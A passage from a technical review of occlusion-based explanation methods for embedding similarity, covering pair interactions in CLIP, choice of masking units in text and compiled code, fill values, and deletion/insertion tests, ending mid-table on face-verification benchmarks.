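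### Doll and dollar

The best argument for pair scores may be an example of a match made for the wrong reason. In one photograph and caption, FIxLIP's strongest pair was the caption token "doll" and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". CLIP seems to have matched the spelling instead of the object. An ordinary map could have highlighted both the token and the patch, but it would have given a reader no reason to connect them.

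This is one example, chosen because it is interesting, and the score alone does not prove that the spelling caused the match. The explanation is useful because it suggests a specific test, which is to paint over the letters "doll" on the patch, or replace them with another word, and measure the similarity again.

Some links may involve more than two parts. In another photograph, a patch containing the letter T and part of an O interacted strongly with a second patch from the same printed word and with the caption token "town". Baniecki and colleagues suspect that all three work together. FIxLIP doesn't score groups of three, so it can only spread such an effect over pairs and single parts.

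### Cost and readability

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. The CLIP version ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches, so an image with a 30-token caption has 226 parts and 25,425 pairs. To keep the regression manageable, Baniecki and colleagues either fit only the 5,880 word–patch pairs or first choose the 72 parts with the strongest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. The second shortcut can discard the matches the method is meant to find. Each of the matching buttons has a single score of zero at p = 0.5, so neither would be chosen, however strong their pair score.

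Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method that needs far fewer model runs in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They train a set of decision trees to predict the similarity from the mask, then compute the interactions exactly from the trees. On 200 COCO pairs, with between 1,000 and 100,000 runs of CLIP, this did better than FIxLIP's regression on the joint deletion test. This is probably partly because 1,000 similarities are too few for a plain regression to determine the roughly 1,800 to 2,600 pair scores in these examples. The trees don't need to estimate every pair, because two parts interact only if they occur on the same branch. The group also tried correcting for errors in the trees, but this took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

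Baniecki and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether people can use FIxLIP's thousands of pair scores. They draw the strongest pairs as red and blue lines between words and patches, and the reader can select one word to see a heat map of only its links. The heat map is probably easier to read, and it looks more familiar. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same game to a medical encoder and adds a parser for the caption.

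Readers also have to learn how to interpret the signs. In a picture of an elephant with a small white bird, the word "bird" has a positive link to the patch showing the bird, but the word's own score is negative because the caption might match the picture better without it. A reader who sees a blue word with a red line could easily mistake this for a contradiction. In the guessing game by Ramamurthy and colleagues, people did better with explanations that included interactions, but those explanations covered pairs of sentences, not dozens of patches and words.

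## Text and program code, and the choice of units to mask

Words depend heavily on one another, which complicates masking even though a text, unlike a photograph, already comes divided into units. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of the words that remain, whereas hiding a patch of sky rarely changes what the rest of a photograph shows. The user also has to choose whether to hide fragments of words, whole words, phrases or sentences, because a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before the encoder processes it.

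### How to hide a word

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses three ways of hiding a token:

- **Deletion** takes the token out and closes the gap. It works even with a service that accepts only plain text, but as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out, it changes the positions of the remaining tokens and requires tokenizing the text again.
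- **A mask token** puts a placeholder where the word was. This keeps the positions, but it suits only encoders that met the placeholder in training.
- **Attention masking** leaves the token in place but stops the other tokens from drawing information from it. If the encoder averages its token vectors to get the embedding, the hidden token also has to be left out of that average, or it will still contribute.

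A method can also hide a token partly. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies the token's input vector by a number between 0 and 1, so the mask can be learned with gradients.

The choice of masking method may matter less than it seems. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared attention masking with random replacement words on two text generators. The results were similar for Mistral 7B, and random words gave slightly less faithful explanations for GPT-2, but the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same. The comparison did not include embeddings.

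Current work on search still uses plain deletion. Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, delete each token i of a query q in turn and compute

score(i) = 1 − cos( F(q), F(q without i) )

The query is its own reference, as in RELAX. The group uses the scores to protect queries sent over an unreliable connection. If each copy of a token gets lost with probability ε, at least one of r copies arrives with probability 1 − εʳ. The sender chooses how many copies of each token to send, within a fixed total, to maximise the sum of (1 − εʳ) · score(i) over all tokens. The group found that sending more copies of important tokens made retrieval more reliable, so the scores contain useful information. But the sum assumes that a token's importance doesn't depend on which other tokens arrive, which is false for a negation.

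### A sentence pair with a negation

In an invented example, an encoder handles negation well, the explained item is "The coffee was not good", and the reference is "The coffee was bad".

| Text after masking | Similarity to "The coffee was bad" |
|---|---|
| The coffee was not good | 0.80 |
| The coffee was good | 0.40 |
| The coffee was not | 0.50 |
| The coffee was | 0.50 |

Hiding "not" lowers the sentence's similarity to the reference by 0.40 and hiding "good" lowers it by 0.30, yet hiding both lowers it by only 0.30. The presence of "good" raises the similarity when "not" is visible, but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 when "not" is hidden.

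Shapley values average these cases and give "not" 0.20 and "good" 0.10. These sum to the correct total of 0.30, but the 0.10 matches neither case. The interaction formula gives the pair 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.40, which shows that the words' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Masking "not good" as one unit gives 0.30, which is easier to read but doesn't show how the words combine.

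Real encoders often respond much less to a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". With the SONAR encoder, their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. Deleting the negation would therefore lower the similarity by 0.02, and an occlusion map would mark "not" as making the sentences more alike. The map would be right about the encoder, although a reader would probably take it for an error.

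*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to encoders learning words from their contexts, which are similar for a statement and its negation. Opitz and colleagues cite a test in which documents differed only by a negation, and most retrieval models ranked them no better than chance.

An encoder can respond consistently to "not" and still place a sentence and its negation close together. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how putting "not" before a concept changes its embedding in the text encoder of an image–caption model. The change was 31 per cent as long as the embedding itself and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. If the embeddings with and without "not" both have length 1, a change of 0.31 leaves their cosine similarity at 1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95.

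### Finding the words that differ

Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, tested whether masking can find the words that make two sentences differ in meaning. They made 1,000 sentence pairs by rewording parts of a sentence, and labelled whether each change altered its meaning. In one pair, changing "restored" to "destroyed" altered the meaning, but changing "1980s" to "eighties" did not.

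They used LIME and SHAP to score how much each word of one sentence adds to its dissimilarity from the other, and marked the words above a threshold. They also proposed a method that replaces words instead of hiding them. It copies every phrase from one sentence into every position in the other and records how much the similarity rises. For "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill", copying "the bird flies" over "the car rides" makes the sentences identical. If the similarity was 0.6 before, the gain is 0.4, which counts towards each of the replaced words. Gains from longer phrases count for less.

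The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the method marked.

| Method | Pairs with a difference in meaning | Pairs without one | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.131 | 0.434 | 0.366 |
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.782 | 0.463 |
| Swapping phrases | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.574 | 0.838 | 0.690 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.640 | 0.895 | 0.750 |
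| Marking every word not in the other sentence | 0.542 | 0.003 | 0.311 |
| Marking nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.429 |

Where the meaning differs, both masking methods do worse than swapping phrases and even than marking every new word. But one of SHAP's figures must be wrong, because in the other rows the overall score is close to the average of the first two columns, weighted by the 57 per cent of pairs that differ in meaning. SHAP's overall score of 0.366 would require about 0.31 in the first column instead of 0.131. With that score, SHAP would be ahead of LIME but still behind swapping.

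Swapping probably does better because it compares a word with its counterpart. Hiding "car" leaves a sentence about something unnamed that rides over a hill, which may be no closer to the sentence about the bird. But LIME scored much better on pairs without a difference, so the two methods' overall scores are nearly equal. With the same encoder, LIME took 1,982 minutes and swapping took 11.

Like the pointing game, this test compares a map with human labels. If an encoder hardly responds when "destroyed" replaces "restored", an accurate map of that encoder would lose points. Lozano and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to encoders being insensitive to small changes in wording. Claude avoids this limit by comparing the sentences directly, but its answers, like GPT-4o's comments on faces, do not explain the encoder's score.

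### Fragments, words or phrases

Splitting words into fragments makes the problem worse. The tokenizer of BiomedCLIP, a medical image–caption encoder, splits "saddle embolus" (a blood clot lodged where the artery to the lungs divides) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Masking these separately gives scores for fragments that mean nothing to a radiologist, and hiding only "dle" leaves the unrelated word "sad" in a radiology caption.

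One remedy is to mask related tokens together. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) lets users group words that belong together, such as a city and its state, and gives each group a single score. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* automates this grouping for FIxLIP, a method that scores image patches, text tokens and pairs of them. The resulting method, ParseFIxLIP, uses a grammar parser to find which words depend on which, then combines each word with its modifiers into one unit. Its developers compared these units with raw tokens, whole words and noun phrases on captioned radiology images.

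The developers measured the area between the insertion and deletion curves, which is larger when the scores better predict which parts affect the similarity. On captions of fewer than 10 words, phrases averaged 0.79 ± 0.41 and raw tokens 0.73 ± 0.34. The spreads are several times the difference of 0.06. If the test used the same 128 short captions as the developers' other measurements, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.036 and 0.030, so the difference could be due to chance. A caption-by-caption comparison could settle this, since both methods explain the same captions. On captions of more than 30 words, raw tokens scored slightly higher than phrases.

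The developers put more weight on adjusted R², which measures how well the fitted scores reproduce the similarities of masked inputs and subtracts a penalty for the number of scores:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of masks and k the number of fitted scores. On long captions, phrases did far better than raw tokens on this measure, while ordinary R² was comparable. But the penalty should be small with the stated 50,000 masks. About 70 units give 2,485 single and pair scores, which would increase the unexplained share, 1 − R², by only 5 per cent. The large gap suggests that the developers computed the adjustment from far fewer masks, so the gap may be due more to the test than to the units.

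The results leave a choice between units that people can read and units that match how the model responds. The developers argue that raw tokens score higher on long captions because they track the model's scattered response to adverbs and background noise. But if hiding an adverb changes the similarity, the adverb affects the model, even if it shouldn't. An explanation that merges the adverb into a phrase may hide a fault that users need to know about.

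Smaller units remain useful, as one of the developers' examples shows. When they turned a scan upside down, ParseFIxLIP linked the phrase "multiloculated hepatic abscess" to areas outside the liver. The scores for the raw tokens showed that "hepatic" dominated the phrase, which the phrase score alone could not have revealed. The model may associate that word with neighbouring organs, which would explain the link. Phrases suit a reader who wants an overview. The reader can then split the highest-scoring phrase and run the method again to see which of its words matter.

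Automatic grouping also makes mistakes. In a caption about a nodule in the breast, the parser put "breast" and "nodule" in separate units. In the explanations of the captioned image, an arrow pointing to the nodule mattered more than the nodule itself.

### Sentences in a longer text

Deleting one word from a long document may hardly move its embedding, so whole sentences are a more practical unit to mask. However, a sentence's score depends on its position as well as its content. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, removed parts of documents and compared the new embeddings with the originals. The median similarity was 10.6 per cent lower when they removed the first half of the sentences than when they removed the last half. When they removed half from the middle, the median similarity was still 95 per cent.

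Whichever sentence came first still had the most influence when the group shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit of putting important information first doesn't fully explain the difference. The group suspects that training causes it, because software usually cuts off the ends of texts that are too long, so encoders are trained on more beginnings than endings. Larger commercial encoders have a similar tendency. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to compare the embeddings of full texts with those of their parts. In one dataset, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

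A high score for an opening sentence is weak evidence that its content matters, because the score may partly reflect the sentence's position. Moving the sentence to the end and scoring it again would help separate the effects of content and position. Deleting the first sentence also puts the second one in the favoured position, a problem that attention masking avoids.

### Instructions in compiled code

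In program code, the instruction is a natural unit to mask. Analysts who examine software without its source code use encoders that turn each compiled function into a vector, so that versions of the same function end up close together. Dannehl, Valenzuela and Kinder studied two such encoders, CLAP and jTrans, in *Which Instructions Matter the Most* (2025). They masked one instruction at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the masked and original functions.

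They used mask tokens because deletion can produce code that no compiler would generate. Deleting a call to another function leaves code that prepares the call's inputs and then clears them away for no reason. Both encoders had also been trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked code resembled their training inputs.

The table shows their example, a short function that frees a block of memory. A lower similarity means the instruction matters more. The relative rank runs from 0 (most important) to 1 (least important).

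| Instruction | Purpose | Similarity when masked | Relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| endbr64 | Marks a permitted jump target | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| sub rsp, 8 | Reserves stack space | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| mov rdi, … | Loads the memory address | 0.965 | 0.33 |
| call free | Frees the memory | 0.498 | 0.00 |
| mov …, 0 | Clears the stored address | 0.932 | 0.17 |
| add rsp, 8 | Releases stack space | 0.998 | 1.00 |
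| retn | Returns to the caller | 0.982 | 0.50 |

Dannehl and colleagues rank the instructions within each function because hiding one instruction changes the embedding of a longer function less. As a simple model, suppose an embedding is the sum of n perpendicular vectors of equal length, one per instruction. Hiding one instruction then leaves a similarity to the original of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.926 for 7 instructions and 0.995 for 100. Without ranking, almost any instruction in a short function would look more important than the key instruction in a long one.

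Ranking discards the size of the effect, as it does in Distance Explainer. The step from 0.498 to 0.932 counts the same as a step between two instructions whose values both round to 0.998. Because instructions differ in length and masking more tokens hides more of the function, the group compared only instructions with the same number of tokens.

In both encoders, calls to other functions mattered more than the average instruction of the same length. In CLAP, this was especially true of calls to library functions with visible names. The same encoders with random weights responded mainly to how many tokens were hidden, so the differences between kinds of instruction came largely from training.

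The method also exposed a fault in jTrans, where endbr64 was among the more important instructions even though it has no effect on what a function computes. CLAP had learned to give it little weight. Compilers add endbr64 only under certain settings, so it can reveal how a function was compiled. An earlier study had found that removing it made jTrans considerably more accurate. As with RELAX, the scores show what determines an embedding, not why two functions match.

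### Splitting a score into token pairs

Masking is only one way to explain text similarity. Opitz and colleagues sort the alternatives into three groups: methods that build readable dimensions into the embedding, methods that match two sets of token vectors, and methods that attribute the score to the inputs. Matching token vectors is quick and easy to display, but each vector contains information from the rest of the sentence, so matching vectors do not necessarily mean matching words.

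Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, attribute the score to pairs of tokens with integrated Jacobians, the technique that XCLIP later applied to images and captions. The method starts from a blank text made of padding tokens and changes it into the real text in small steps. At each step, it computes the Jacobian, which records how each coordinate of the embedding responds to each input value. Averaging over the steps and multiplying by the total change in a token's input gives a vector uᵢ for that token's contribution to the embedding. Doing the same for the other text gives vectors vⱼ. If the blank text has an embedding of zero, each set of vectors adds up to the full embedding, so

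similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

The method gives every token pair an exact share of the score. For two sentences about coffee that scored 0.82, it linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. It did so without deleting "not", so it never had to score a sentence with the opposite meaning.

This exactness requires changing the model. An ordinary encoder does not give a blank text an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues subtract the blank text's embedding from every embedding. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replace it with the dot product. Both changes alter the scores, and the model needs fine-tuning to work well again, so the method explains the adjusted model rather than the one already in use.

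The group measured the loss by how well the scores correlated with human similarity ratings. With cosine similarity, their best model fell from 87.6 to 85.9 after the adjustment, a drop they call modest. But the token pairs add up to the dot product, so that is the score the method explains exactly, and in the adjusted model it reached only 82.6, 5 points below the standard model with cosine similarity.

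The average over steps is also an approximation, and it can take a lot of computation. For this model, 50 steps were enough to split the score among the vectors at layer nine with an error of about 0.005. Layer seven needed 1,000 steps, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to shrink after 2,500. The coffee example uses layer nine, where vectors already mix information from different words, so the shares may not belong to individual words even if they add up perfectly.

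A short list of the strongest pairs does not reliably explain the score, even when the full table is exact. The strongest 5 per cent of pairs added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative shares often cancel. The deviation fell below 5 points only when the list included at least 78 per cent of all pairs.

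An approximate version from 2024 works on existing encoders without fine-tuning, and Opitz and colleagues report that its scores correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. The exact version guarantees that the scores for the pairs add up to the similarity. In the approximate version, as in XCLIP, they add up to the interaction between the two inputs, measured against blank ones. Suppose two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the same blank text. The scores then add up to 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.2, so they can't be read as shares of 0.8.

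Both versions need access to the model's internals. According to Opitz and colleagues, they take two backward passes, which compute gradients, for every coordinate of the embedding. An encoder with 768 coordinates therefore needs 1,536 passes, each covering all the steps. For short sentences, masking can be exact in a different sense. Two sentences of 10 words have 1,024 possible masks each, so 2,048 encoder runs give the similarity of every combination. The resulting Shapley or Banzhaf scores have no sampling error, though they still depend on how the words were hidden.

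Recent work on search engines also uses gradients and learned features. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) scores each query word with integrated gradients, averages the scores over the top results, and treats words with low or negative scores as candidates for rewording. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain matches by features of meaning instead of words. They train a sparse autoencoder to find these features, then alter them in the document embeddings to test whether the relevance score changes. This avoids broken sentences, but unlike with masked words, someone has to describe what each feature means.

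## What replaces the hidden parts, and how the maps are tested

A text encoder can often leave a hidden token out of its calculation, but most image encoders need a value for every pixel. An occlusion map of an image therefore depends on both the part hidden and the values that replace it. The usual tests of these maps also hide parts of the image, so the choice of replacement values can distort both the map and the test results.

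### The question behind each fill

Suppose a user compares a photograph of a car with one of a bicycle and wants to know how one of the car's wheels affects the distance between the two embeddings. Each common replacement for the wheel measures a slightly different effect.

| Fill | What the wheel's score measures |
|---|---|
| Black or mean colour | The effect of putting a plain patch where the wheel was |
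| Blur | The effect of losing the wheel's detail while its rough shape and colour remain |
| Part of another photograph | The effect of putting unrelated real content there |
| Generated content | The effect of putting something there that fits the rest of the car, perhaps another wheel |

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that RISE applies its masks after preprocessing. For the network they tested, preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, so pixels that the mask sets to zero take that colour, not black. They also found that a weak blur can leave the object recognisable, so they used a stronger one.

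The table does not show a more basic choice, which is how to define "absent". Sarpong and Commey distinguish two definitions. One averages the model's output over fills chosen without regard to the visible parts. The other averages it over inputs that match the visible parts, which generated content is meant to approximate. The two definitions generally give the same result only if the parts of an input are independent. The parts of a photograph are not, since a car nearly always has wheels.

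Generated content looks the most natural, but it can put back the evidence it was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generator asked to replace the snow paints more snow, so the snow seems not to matter. Asked to replace the dog, it also paints snow, which adds evidence for "husky". Similarly, a map made with generated content could fail to show that two photographs match because both contain snow.

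Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so hidden patches can be left out instead of filled in. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, and their transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. A standard ResNet-50 soon changed its prediction when patches were blacked out, even if they covered unimportant regions.

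### Two hazards for distances

A fill can resemble the reference. If the reference is a photograph taken at night, a black patch may bring the explained item closer to it no matter what the patch covers. In the three-region example, with (1, 0) as the reference, hiding a region set its contribution to zero. The table shows the effect of hiding each region if the fill adds its own contribution.

| Region | Fill contributes nothing | Fill contributes (1, 0) | Fill contributes (0, 1) |
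|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.832 | 0.385 | 0.832 |
| B | −0.168 | −0.168 | −0.117 |
| C | 0 | −0.062 | 0.125 |

C has no influence of its own, but it looks like a dissimilarity region with one fill and a similarity region with the other. A's score falls by more than half when the fill points towards the reference, because the fill partly compensates for A's absence.

A quick check is to encode an image made only of the fill and measure its distance to the reference. If the two are unusually close, another fill is safer. Plain images are not neutral to a network. When Picard and colleagues gave a classifier images made entirely of fill, it confidently predicted some class for most fills.

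Their remedy is to design a fill for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This suits a classifier, but many image search systems use that layer as the embedding. Cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of zeros, and a vector close to zero may point in any direction, so the remedy does not carry over directly to cosine distance.

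The other hazard arises when a method masks both inputs, because the shared fill can make them look alike, which is why Lu and colleagues masked one face at a time. As a simple model, let each embedding be a mixture of (1 − h) parts content and h parts fill, where h is the hidden share of the image. If the two contents and the fill are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the similarity of the masked images is

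cos = h² / ((1 − h)² + h²)

The similarity between the images rises from 0 when they are intact to 0.1 with a quarter of each hidden, 0.5 with half hidden and 0.9 with three quarters hidden. The interaction formula for pairs of parts adds the similarity measured with both parts hidden, so a shared fill can give unrelated parts a positive score. Captions and images do not share a fill, so this problem affects comparisons between them less.

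Jain and colleagues' results suggest that real networks behave somewhat like this model, although the study did not measure distances. When the researchers blacked out half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions for photographs of many different subjects shifted towards the same few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A classifier computes its prediction from its last embedding, so the embeddings of these photographs had probably moved closer together. Dropping patches from the transformer's input did not cause this shift.

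### Experiments that vary the fill

Jain and colleagues also measured how much the fill colour changes a map. They made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed only slightly more than random maps would. Training the network on images with half of the patches missing made it less sensitive to missing patches, but this produces a different network from the one the user wanted to explain.

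Brunke and colleagues repeated RISE with black, grey, white, mean-colour and blurred fills. In one photograph, changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another. Chance variation in the masks is unlikely to explain these differences, because the group used 16,384 masks and kept only images whose maps were stable between runs. These are selected examples, and the group does not report how often the fill made such a difference.

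The evidence on embeddings is more reassuring but less direct. In an appendix to *RELAX*, Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced the usual zeros with random noise whose mean and spread at each pixel roughly matched those of the training images. They compared how well the two sets of maps located labelled objects, using three scores, three encoders and two collections of photographs. Zeros did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Most differences were below one percentage point, and the largest was 3.0 points, for SimCLR.

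The group concludes that the change in pixel values did not affect the explanations. But these scores would not reveal a difference between two maps that both highlight a dog, one marking its head as important and the other its legs. The noise also looks like static rather than a natural image, because it preserves the statistics of each pixel separately but not the relation between neighbouring pixels.

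In text, a poor fill can overwhelm the effect of hiding a particular passage, which is what the test is meant to measure. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces a model's answers back to parts of its input, compared blank tokens with a fill that gives every hidden token the same average vector. Hiding a random passage with blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, making each token about 3 per cent less probable. The average vector lowered it by 1.70 nats per token, making each token about five and a half times less probable, and the drop was the same whichever passage was hidden. On video and audio, the two fills gave similar results.

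A fill's effect also depends on the model. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) hid random parts of photographs and measured how much probability the classifier still gave to its original label. A ResNet50 trained with a more elaborate procedure remained confident when plain patches covered much of the image, but a standard ResNet50 did not. People cannot tell by looking at a masked picture which of the two models it will disrupt.

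The choice of fill changed this measure by 0.188, more than the number of hidden regions (0.074), the model (0.055) or the shape of the regions (0.037). Content from a generative model preserved the label best. Blücher and colleagues treat a preserved label as a sign of a reliable fill, but it could also mean that the generator restored what the mask had removed. A perfect restoration would get the best possible score, but the map would be blank.

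### Deletion and insertion tests hide parts too

Single-part occlusion removes each part in turn, measures the effect, and ranks the part with the largest effect first. If a deletion test uses the same parts and the same fill, no other map can therefore do better at the first step. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) makes the related point that the best possible deletion order for the whole test, found by brute force, is itself a kind of occlusion map.

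The test can also repeat the map's errors. In the example above, the fill that contributes (1, 0) makes C look like a dissimilarity region. Deleting C with the same fill raises the similarity from 0.832 to 0.894, so the test appears to confirm the mistake.

The choice of fill can decide which method scores best, even for a linear model. Let the output be the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the features, with weights (1, 3) and inputs (6, 1). Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is 6 for the first feature and 3 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, or 0.5 and 1.5, so the second feature has the larger effect. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, occlusion and RISE are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero, while plain gradients are among the best when noise is added.

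They found the same instability in real networks. They tested more than 15 explanation methods with 11 fills, and the deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The stable ranking may therefore mostly show which maps bring a strange image back to normal fastest.

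The positions of the hidden pixels also matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random deletion order to such a comparison and found that the output falls partly because isolated missing pixels make the image unnatural, regardless of the information they carried. Brunke and colleagues give an example of the consequences. For a photograph of a flamingo, switching the test's fill between blur and mean colour changed whether the RISE or Grad-CAM map scored better.

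### Separating the test from the fill

Blücher and colleagues tried to remove the fill's influence by combining two deletion orders. Let M be the area under the curve when the most important parts go first, L the area when the least important go first, and R the area for a random order. A good map has a low M and a high L. Its advantage over random deletion is R − M in one order and L − R in the other, and the sum is

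(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

A fill that damages the image lowers all three areas, and R shows by how much. Because R drops out of the sum, much of this general damage should cancel.

They checked this on 100 photographs with 40 versions of the test, one for every combination of five fills, four numbers of regions and two networks. They used each version to rank several gradient-based methods and a random order. Removing the most important parts first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. The combined score produced only seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Picard and colleagues report that the rankings were less consistent when they tested more methods and fills, so combining the scores reduces the inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it.

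The same idea suits the two deletion orders for a distance. If the fill resembles the reference, both runs move the input closer to the reference, and subtracting one curve from the other removes much of this shared shift. A map can also earn a good combined score when only one of the two curves can change much, as happened with Distance Explainer's bee pictures.

Blücher and colleagues then measured how much occlusion methods gain from filling hidden parts the same way the test does. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same fill and 0.40 with the worst alternative, the mean colour. Even the lower score was ahead of every other method. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, scored 0.35, and hiding one part at a time scored 0.33, even with the same fill as the test.

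So occlusion does not automatically score best. Using the same fill in the method and the test raised scores by up to 0.07, which is enough to reverse a close comparison but not to explain all of the Shapley values' lead. Testing with a different fill is only a partial control, because a method that hides parts still takes the same general approach as the test.

### Optimising the score directly

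If deletion and insertion scores measure the quality of a map, one could train a network to maximise them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, a successor to NEM-U. The area under an insertion curve is the average of the model's output over all numbers k of visible pixels. During training, Ra-NEM therefore draws k at random, keeps the k pixels that the second network ranks highest, and fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It rewards the second network if the classifier still gives its original label a high probability.

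The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, RISE scored far below the best achievable, and even integrated gradients beat it. This is further evidence that the test does not automatically favour methods that hide parts. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came only fifth, well behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map from past training instead of running the classifier on masked copies of the new image.

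Ra-NEM was trained with the fills that the test uses, zeros and blur, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. A version for ConvNeXt trained only with noise scored 0.465, almost the same as the full version. The size of the lead did depend on the test's fill. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 when both halves of the test used zeros and by 0.063 when both used blur.

A high score is weaker evidence for a method trained to achieve it, since the training could exploit any flaw in the test. In some cases, no single ranking is right for every k. Suppose region A alone gives a similarity of 0.5, B and C give 0 separately but 1 together, and adding B or C to A changes nothing. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so any ranking is wrong for at least one of the two sizes. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of optimality assumes such cases do not occur.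 Their method can in principle use the similarity of embeddings instead of a class probability, but they tested it only on classifiers.

### The case for removal tests

Deletion tests are still meaningful despite these criticisms. For a fixed fill, such as grey, masking a given set of pixels changes the distance by a definite amount. That change is a fact about the model even if the masked image is unlike the training data, and a map that predicts it is right about the model in that respect. Every attribution method compares the input with some notion of absence, as Sarpong and Commey argue, so a test that uses the same notion checks whether the map correctly describes the effect it was built to measure.

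Users sometimes care about how a system responds when part of the input is missing, such as when a scarf hides part of a face, a camera lens gets dirty, or an unreliable connection loses words from a query. This justifies masking less well for a traveller whom a border gate has rejected, who has no interest in how the system responds to grey squares. If the map and the test fill the hidden parts in the same way, they can agree perfectly without explaining the rejection.

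Analysts can narrow this gap by making a separate map with each of several fills and testing each map with a different fill. A region that keeps its sign across all the maps is a safer finding than one that changes from similarity to dissimilarity when the fill changes from black to grey.

### Faces with planted differences

Researchers can test a map without artificial fills if they know what caused the decision. The composite images used to test FIxLIP let researchers control where each object is, but not what the encoder responds to. Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* by planting features that changed the system's decisions.

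The Patch-LFW benchmark alters pairs of photographs from LFW, where the four encoders tested made errors on at most 0.5 per cent of pairs. In pairs showing the same person, one photograph has 27 squares from a stranger's face pasted into it. In pairs showing different people, squares are pasted in so that the two photographs have them in common. Each square is 16 pixels wide and placed at random. After these changes, the systems rejected 44 to 65 per cent of the same-person pairs and accepted 43 to 66 per cent of the different-person pairs, depending on the encoder.

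To test a map, Huber and colleagues restored the original photograph in the places the map marked as responsible for the decision, 5 per cent of the pixels at a time. They started with the most similar pixels if the system had accepted the pair, and the least similar if it had rejected it. Pixels outside the planted squares did not change. With a good map, this order reaches the planted squares early, so the error rate falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The test needs no black or grey patches, and it ends with an ordinary photograph.

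The table lists the areas for two of the encoders. xSSAB is the group's own gradient method, and the figures for xFace cover its three variants.

| Method | ArcFace, false matches | ArcFace, false rejections | CurricularFace, false matches | CurricularFace, false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace (occlusion) | 4.58–6.86 | 5.31–7.83 | 3.49–3.62 | 2.80–2.85 |
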